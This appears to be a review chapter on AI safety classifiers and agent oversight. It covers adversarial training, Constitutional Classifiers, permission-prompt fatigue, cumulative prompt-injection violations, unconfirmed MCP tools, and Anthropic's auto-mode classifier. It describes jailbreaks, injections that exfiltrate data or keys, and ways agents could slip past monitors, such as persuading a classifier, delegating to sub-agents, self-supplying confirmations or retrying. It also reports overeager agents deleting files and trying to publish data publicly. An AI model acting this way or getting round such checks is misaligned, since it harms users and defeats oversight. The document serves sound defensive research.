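### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the failure rate on ordinary text, where each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. This can happen because the failure rate and the contractors' times measure different things.

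A failure rate is an average over the inputs a system normally receives, so each kind of failure counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a filter misses every injury described with a certain phrase, which the generator uses once in a million sentences. This barely raises the failure rate, but anyone who discovers the phrase can defeat the filter every time. Worst-case reliability depends on whether such failures exist and how hard they are to find.

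In Redwood's experiment, someone reading random outputs would have to go through about 33,000 to find one failure of the baseline filter, whereas a contractor with the software needed 13 minutes. Even against the final classifier, a contractor working at the average pace would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

Both quantities are also hard to measure when a filter is good. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million labelled outputs with no failures. More sampling doesn't help measure worst-case reliability. The researchers could only measure how long particular people took to defeat the filter with particular methods, and a more skilled opponent might be much faster.

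Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is also limited because it needs a concrete example of each failure. Someone who studies a model might be able to tell that it will fail in a certain class of situations without being able to construct an example. The researchers suggest a looser version, called relaxed adversarial training, that would also accept other evidence of failure.

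### The researchers' later assessment

Four months after the paper appeared, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), published the team's assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and the project "fell well short of that target". Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer or removed the most blatant ones. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, took about 40 minutes to write a sentence that states outright that a man dies violently. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass. The team also regretted that its first announcement had been too positive.

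The team's own choices could explain the result, so it did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led them towards ambiguous cases, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The classifier may also have been too small to learn from about 6,000 examples. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, it accepted over 99% of the software-assisted examples held out for validation, although most software-assisted examples described injuries.

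The team retrained the classifier only once during the final round, so contractors could keep using the same few tactics. dmz suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise text written by contractors. If so, the doubled times overstate how much more robust it became, because contractors supplied both the training data and the test.

He also came to think it was the wrong task. The classifier could miss an injury because it didn't understand the story, and a bigger model would fix many such misses without teaching anyone much about alignment. The catastrophes that most worry the team, such as a system breaking into a data centre and feeding the centre's operators false data, require skill. A system that skilled should easily be able to refrain from causing them, given the right incentives, so its failures would reflect its aims more than its abilities.

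In the comments on the post, the researcher Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a much larger model, classified Thomas's sentence correctly when told to work through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had written the sentence to defeat a different model, and that the useful test would be how easily the same tools could find failures in GPT-3. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 had also misclassified the sentence when asked for an immediate answer, which suggests that the reasoning helped. But one example can't show how well a classifier that reasons would perform against someone trying to defeat that classifier.

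### Written rules and synthetic examples

Developers of safety classifiers have since largely changed where their training examples come from. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters to stop a chatbot from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a "constitution", a list of written rules on which content to block and which to permit. A language model not trained to refuse harmful requests then wrote questions and answers in every category. The researchers translated and paraphrased this material to add variety. They also had a model generate new attempts to get past the filter, which contractors had largely done at Redwood. They trained the classifiers on all of this and a large pool of harmless text.

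Redwood also had a written rule, its definition of an injury, but people had to apply it to every example. In the newer method, people write the rules, a model applies them, and people test the result. When the standard changes, developers can edit the rules and generate new data without paying anyone to label everything again. But an omission in the rules can affect thousands of examples at once.

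The rules for permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions. Sharma and colleagues found them essential for keeping the classifier from refusing too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual filter for user requests. Its developers fix the constitution before generating any data, and for each kind of harm they also specify the legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism, legal discussion or support for victims. A topic label like "violence" covers both harmful and legitimate uses, so it can't separate them. Some developers of agents now write similar rules for tool calls.

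The new classifiers have faced far more adversarial testing than Redwood's. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably draws out detailed answers across the forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused many legitimate requests. A later version raised refusals in normal use by only 0.38 percentage points, but the evidence for its robustness comes from automated tests. In those tests, the chatbot refused over 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

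*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had a low refusal rate and was also tested by people trying to defeat it. A classifier that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first can be strict because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal, much as false alarms in Redwood's system led to another draw. The system flagged 0.05% of normal traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of attempts nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced highly detailed answers to all the target questions.

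These results are not directly comparable with Redwood's because both the method and the standard of success differ. Redwood counted a single sentence describing an injury as a failure. Anthropic mainly tested for a way past the safeguards that worked across most of a subject, because it reasoned that an amateur would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. People extracted some harmful information from the 2025 prototype, so it failed by Redwood's standard.

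## What people approve when an agent asks

Redwood's contractors labelled sentences as their job, using a written definition of an injury. People who use a coding agent make similar judgments about commands they didn't write, while doing other work, and usually nobody checks their answers. Those answers are the last defence against a dangerous command and the obvious source of labels for training a blocker.

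### The permission prompt in Claude Code

A permission prompt shows the action an agent proposes, usually as the text of a command. The user can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and stop the agent from asking about similar actions. Developers disagree about when a prompt should appear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default settings of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before editing project files with their built-in tools, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor make these edits without asking. Claude Code's original default required approval for every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

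In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; in March it had reported 93%. It attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who answer repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users' high approval rate doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful overseer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewing agent in Codex approved an even larger share, about 99% of the actions it examined. Judging users' oversight requires knowing whether the 3% they refuse are the dangerous ones, which can't be determined from the approval rate.

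Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they do read them. But users might reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and rejecting it only leads to another round of planning. We can't infer from the contrast between plans and commands how many commands the same users should have refused.

The users' settings are stronger evidence that people want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Allowing Python is barely narrower than allowing any command, since a Python program can also delete files. In addition,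 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" silently expands what an agent may do, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow it again. A user who clicks it after ten harmless commands has also approved the eleventh without seeing it. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still receive after making these exemptions.

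Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions, and then surveyed 115. The practitioners considered the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. How closely they looked also depended on how much they trusted the agent and how little time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A user who refuses may object to one action or to the agent's whole approach, so the researchers recommend letting the user indicate which.

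Some people who stop answering prompts still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an analysis by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. This may be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption cannot undo a command that has already deleted something irreplaceable.

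### What users had approved when files were damaged

Zhong and colleagues also examined what happens when agents misuse their access to files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them issues filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and reviewed its work.

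Each report was traced to the model, the program around it, the user's review, or some combination of these. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given the user enough information. The two groups overlap slightly.

In most of these cases, the user saw no approval prompt and so could not have misjudged one. In one report, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

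The other 31 reports are about prompts that even an attentive user might have misread. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project folder, it asked to run a script that would check whether the file existed, make the edit and search the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. The user had to work out from the script that one word in one file would change.

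These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people publish reports when something goes wrong and would rarely write one about a prompt that led them to refuse a bad command. The reports do suggest that much of the harm occurs after people have switched the prompts off, so a study of how well people answer prompts will miss it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how people answer permission prompts while it was preparing to make auto mode the default. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it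 caused no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
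| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. Asking them to review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50, which could explain some of the decline unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

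Fatigue within a session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Shorter sessions would reduce fatigue but probably wouldn't help with these other causes.

Testers approved 910 dangerous commands. A blocker trained on their answers would have seen all 910 labelled as harmless, more than six times the number of dangerous commands labelled correctly. Mislabelled frames had weakened the blocker even in Road Runner, where the overseer was a researcher watching for one kind of accident.

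The testers' 13.6% has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose unsaved work is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The test also covered only one type of event, a dangerous command swapped in from outside. An overeager agent, by contrast, arrives at its dangerous command by working on the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" leads naturally to a command that deletes branches. A command that doesn't follow from the user's request may be easier for a classifier to catch than one that nearly does. It might also be easier for an attentive person to catch, so it is unclear how this affects the gap between the classifier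 and the person.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands in the experiment. The classifier's false-positive rate was low in other tests, but without figures for both gates, the study doesn't fully compare them.

Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its coding agent, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. In August, it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, but in March it had conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. These statements can both be true, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

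Anthropic supplements the experiment with sessions from real projects that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also depend on what the pipeline flags. If it flagged trivial incidents more often in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage would fall even if the agent did just as much damage.

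### Asking less often

If people stop reading prompts because they get too many, one remedy is to ask only about actions that matter. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an agent that works this way. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while those that never are, such as scrolling a page, go ahead without approval. Clicking a button is labelled maybe, because it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve it. This reduces the number of prompts, but if the model mistakes a purchase for an ordinary click, the purchase goes ahead without the user's approval.

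Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on a model's review, and the third wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

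The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also gave the weakest protection. The group with rules blocked a share of excessive actions 20.1 percentage points lower than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the model (3.2 to 25.8). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved most of the actions they should have refused, including 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

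Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. "Ask" seems like a careful answer when someone is writing a rule, but it postpones the decision until the person faces a prompt again. It is less clear why people with fewer prompts made worse decisions at them. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the problems, but the study compared three whole designs, so it can't isolate the cause.

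Zhong and colleagues moved most of the review to the end of the session. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on a provisional version of the files and makes no change permanent until the user accepts it. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to access sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. At the end, the user sees which files changed, instead of a series of commands whose effects they would have to guess.

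On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes remained provisional, so the user could still reject them. But this protection covers only files, so it can't take back a sent message. A tired user could also accept the final list of changes as quickly as they would approve a prompt.

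### A permitted step that completes a forbidden workflow

Even someone who reads every approval prompt carefully may not have the information to answer correctly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

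The file in that request contains data the user said not to send, which was copied into it several steps earlier. The request itself looks normal because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is a plausible name for a summary. A reviewer can't know what the file contains if the prompt shows only the pending action.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the action itself. The Atari experiments had only local violations, which the overseer could see in the current frame. For the invoices, the state *s* must include the file's history as well as the user's restriction.

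The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and gives the combined effect in one place: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The screen links that statement to the recorded events behind it. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

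Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media tested the screen in four groups of 20, each with a different design. Every volunteer answered 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
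| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 to 39 across the first three designs, which add information step by step. They fell further, to 29, with the ledger, which contains the same facts as the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that last reduction at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger is probably better than the log, but 20 people per design is too few to rule out that it makes no difference.

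The ledger didn't help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either design. The researchers suggest one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

A decision took 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the short description, which would add about 14 minutes to a session with 50 prompts. People also found the two detailed designs considerably more demanding and refused slightly more of the harmless requests when using them. Showing such a screen for every command could cause the fatigue that leads people to turn prompts off.

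The volunteers were much more suspicious than Anthropic's testers. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, and Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. The studies differed in their tasks and participants, and also in how often requests were dangerous. Half the requests were unsafe in one study and 7 of 18 in the other, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. People who keep seeing unsafe requests have a reason to keep looking for them. Real dangers are rare, so the testers' lower figure may be closer to ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the frequency of unsafe requests in future studies.

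Software has to collect the history for the ledger without relying on the agent's own account. It records each tool call with its arguments and effects, and tracks which files came from which. When the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*k*</sub>, the new file inherits the recorded ancestry *L* of all of them:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>)

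In the example, report.csv is derived from the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it. A file that really contained only totals would also be derived from those rows, so the software has to check how the agent produced report.csv against the user's restriction. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

The researchers also tested this software as a gate without a person, set to block both violations and unknowns. They used two small language models as agents. Unauthorised effects occurred in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate. In a separate test, the software caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of accumulated state. A gate that judges each action alone may therefore miss many violations of this kind.

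These results depend on a complete record. When some events were missing, the software caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. In practice, an agent may use tools that don't log everything they do.

### Tools that run without asking anyone

All these studies assume that somebody receives an approval prompt. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. A server provides the tools, such as one that deletes database records, and a host is the application in which the user works with the agent. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require the host or the server to enforce this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of hosts and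 servers to find out whether either prompts the user for confirmation.

Based on a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, an estimated 90% of destructive tools, meaning those that can do things like delete data, send messages or move money, have no server-side confirmation step (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Most of the others run only if the call includes an argument such as "confirm=true", which the model can add itself. In one set of test runs where the user had asked for a deletion, the model included the confirmation in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

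Such a confirmation argument might make a model reconsider a mistake, but it doesn't require a person to approve the action. When Yao and colleagues tested prompt injections that called for an extra deletion, the models often supplied the confirmation for that deletion too.

A server can also send the user a question through the host, but only if the host supports this. The sample contained 168 destructive tools that do this by default. If the host can't pass on the question, 38 of them don't run, 100 instead accept a confirmation that the model can supply, and 30 run without confirmation.

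Hosts are also inconsistent about asking for approval. Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 7 prompt the user before ordinary MCP calls, 1 decides from labels the server attaches to its tools, and 1 uses a classifier. The other 32 have no approval step by default. These include all 16 toolkits for building agents, whose makers leave approval to the developers who use them. Some server authors skip confirmation because they expect the host to handle it.

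Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their coded sample with each of the 25 hosts that were finished applications. In 60.7% of these pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, lowered the figure to 47.5%. These are shares of possible combinations under default settings, so they don't measure how often real calls go unapproved. Popular combinations may be safer or more dangerous than average, and users can change the defaults.

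The most effective change would be for every host to prompt unless the server had labelled a tool read-only or non-destructive. That would reduce the unapproved share from 60.7% to 5.4% for the sampled tools, although some of the remaining tools carry a false label. It would also cause many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

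## Anthropic's auto mode: a classifier in place of the approving user

If every application asked before each tool call that might destroy something, people would have even more prompts to click through. Auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026, has a model answer the prompts instead. It is mainly for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks so that the agent could work without interruption.

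Unlike the Atari blocker, which learned from a person's vetoes, the classifier in auto mode is a general-purpose language model that works from a written prompt. At launch it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with more than twenty rules on what to block. Human decisions serve mainly as test cases, so Anthropic could check whether the classifier would have denied a dangerous action that an employee had denied.

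### From the allowlist to the sub-agents

Auto mode first lets a fixed list of read-only tools run and applies the user's permission rules. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for Python, because that rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend can't be complete. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that one of them can let through a destructive argument the user didn't foresee. A cautious user can suspend those too, which sends nearly every shell command to the classifier but means waiting for more verdicts.

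Edits to files in the project folder also skip the classifier, except for edits to certain protected files. The reasoning is that users can review these changes through version control, and that checking every edit would slow down routine coding.

The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and any action it doesn't flag runs. The second stage receives the same material for each flagged action, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The two stages work much like those in Cunningham and colleagues' chatbot filters.

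The prompt directs the classifier to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks. Several commands joined together count as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's own repository and the servers already linked to that repository, but an organisation can add others.

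After an action runs, a separate probe scans its output for prompt injections before the agent reads it. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning reminding the agent to follow the user's request. The suspicious text stays in place, so the agent may still follow an injection, but the classifier must accept the resulting tool call before it can run.

An agent can also start a second agent, called a sub-agent, and hand it part of the work. This could defeat the classifier, because the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the sub-agent's session, and everything in them would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare it with the user's request. It then checks the sub-agent's actions as usual. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews the whole history in case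 the sub-agent read an injection. This last check only attaches a warning to the sub-agent's report, since the actions have already run.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

At launch, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's own prose and the output of its tools.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving an action. An agent that wants to delete a branch might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the branch is definitely its own, and a classifier that reads the claim might approve the deletion because of it. Anthropic also removed tool output, because prompt injections enter through it. It gives the example of a file that instructs the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation".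 The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the keys to be sent anywhere.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool output made it worse at judging overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Removing the user's messages and leaving only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

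Under this design, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a job on a shared computing cluster, and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found that one, picked the closest name, or made it up. The tool output would show which, but the classifier doesn't have it. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed them more of an action's history, so leaving out the tool output is a substantial loss. Anthropic accepts that loss in order to resist injections.

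Anthropic has since restored some context through channels it considers safer. According to its documentation as of November 2026, the classifier also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether the project contains any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also gets information about whether a push would go to a public or a private repository. In each case, Anthropic chose a particular fact to supply, which works for dangers it has thought of.

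### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by employees and was used to measure how often the classifier blocked ordinary work. The second contained 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to an outsider, many of them disguised.

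| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls blocked needlessly | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number" because it comes from agents that went too far while trying to help.

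That number is also uncertain, since about 9 misses in 52 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that an agent attempted in a real session and that somebody then recorded and labeled.

The 17% figure could be too low for two further reasons. The set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's input, and a system usually does somewhat better on cases used to design it than on new ones.

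To see what the rates mean in practice, suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. The real proportion is unknown.

| | 10 dangerous actions | 9,990 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | about 8 | about 40 |
| Allowed | about 2 | about 9,950 |

About one in six blocks stops a dangerous action. The first stage alone would have caught 9 of the 10 dangerous actions but also blocked about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 of those harmless blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. Across the confidence interval, 1 to 3 of the 10 would get through. Anthropic still calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who has switched off all checks.

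### Permission that doesn't reach far enough

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but treated something the user had said as permission for it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The request is related to the force-push but does not authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as covering the new action too.

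The classifier detected signs of consent but didn't check whether the user had consented to the consequences. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall. A classifier that required explicit permission for every consequence would presumably block much of what users do want, because people rarely spell out their requests that fully.

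Anthropic later documented stricter and more explicit rules. A few prohibitions, including the built-in one on exfiltration, hold whatever the user says. The user can override most others, but only with a message that directly describes the action the agent is about to take. To authorise a force-push, for example, the user must ask for one, as in "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" is too general. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new one.

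Users can also state prohibitions in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier should enforce them until the user lifts them. But Claude Code doesn't store these as rules. The classifier reads them from the conversation at each check, so a prohibition can be lost when the program condenses a long session to save space. A rule written in the settings isn't lost this way.

It is unclear how much the new rules help, because a language model still has to interpret them and Anthropic's August announcement contained no new result for the 52 actions. *Ajar* (2026), an outside comparison of defences for agents, confirms how much weight the user's words carry. It tested auto mode by prompting an agent to propose particular calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which an application's developer normally writes, but allowed all of them when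 the same instruction was in the user's message. Allowing them is correct if the user meant what the message requested, but it leaves little protection for a user who unknowingly asks for something dangerous.

### What happens after a denial

When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied this, and the agent asked the user what to do next.

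After a needless denial, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. This matters because, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, sees a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure in sessions of 25 harmless actions.

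Auto mode goes back to prompting the user after the classifier denies 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how often an agent can retry a dangerous action. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, which is a pessimistic assumption, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. The limit of 20 covers agents whose denials are spread out among harmless actions. Users can't change either limit, and auto mode resumes if they approve the action in the prompt.

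In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit on denials. By November, it no longer did; according to Anthropic, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent carries on. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also means that repeated denials in unattended runs no longer stop the agent or bring in a person.

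### Evidence that Anthropic produced or commissioned

Besides the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic published three sets of results in August to support making auto mode the default. It produced the first itself by regrading the sessions its safety pipeline had flagged. It graded harm from 0, for a reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. The figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode count sessions with unrequested harm of grade 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap persisted at every other severity level the company tested, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain it. But the comparison doesn't correct for users having chosen their own mode.

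The second came from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%.

This combined figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had been shown. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks of the same kind. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions. It also warns against reading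 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

For the third, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or password theft.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | With the automated reviewer | Without it |
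|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Auto mode scored clearly better than Auto-review, its equivalent in Codex, but the test provides much stronger evidence about the models than about the classifiers. Anthropic itself describes it as a measurement of the underlying model. The right-hand column shows that the Claude models resisted almost every attack without any gate. A rate of 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, if it averages the same three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. In Codex, the reviewer removed more than two thirds of the successful attacks.

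None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they consisted of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of about 4% on the true success rate, with 95% confidence. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4%. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

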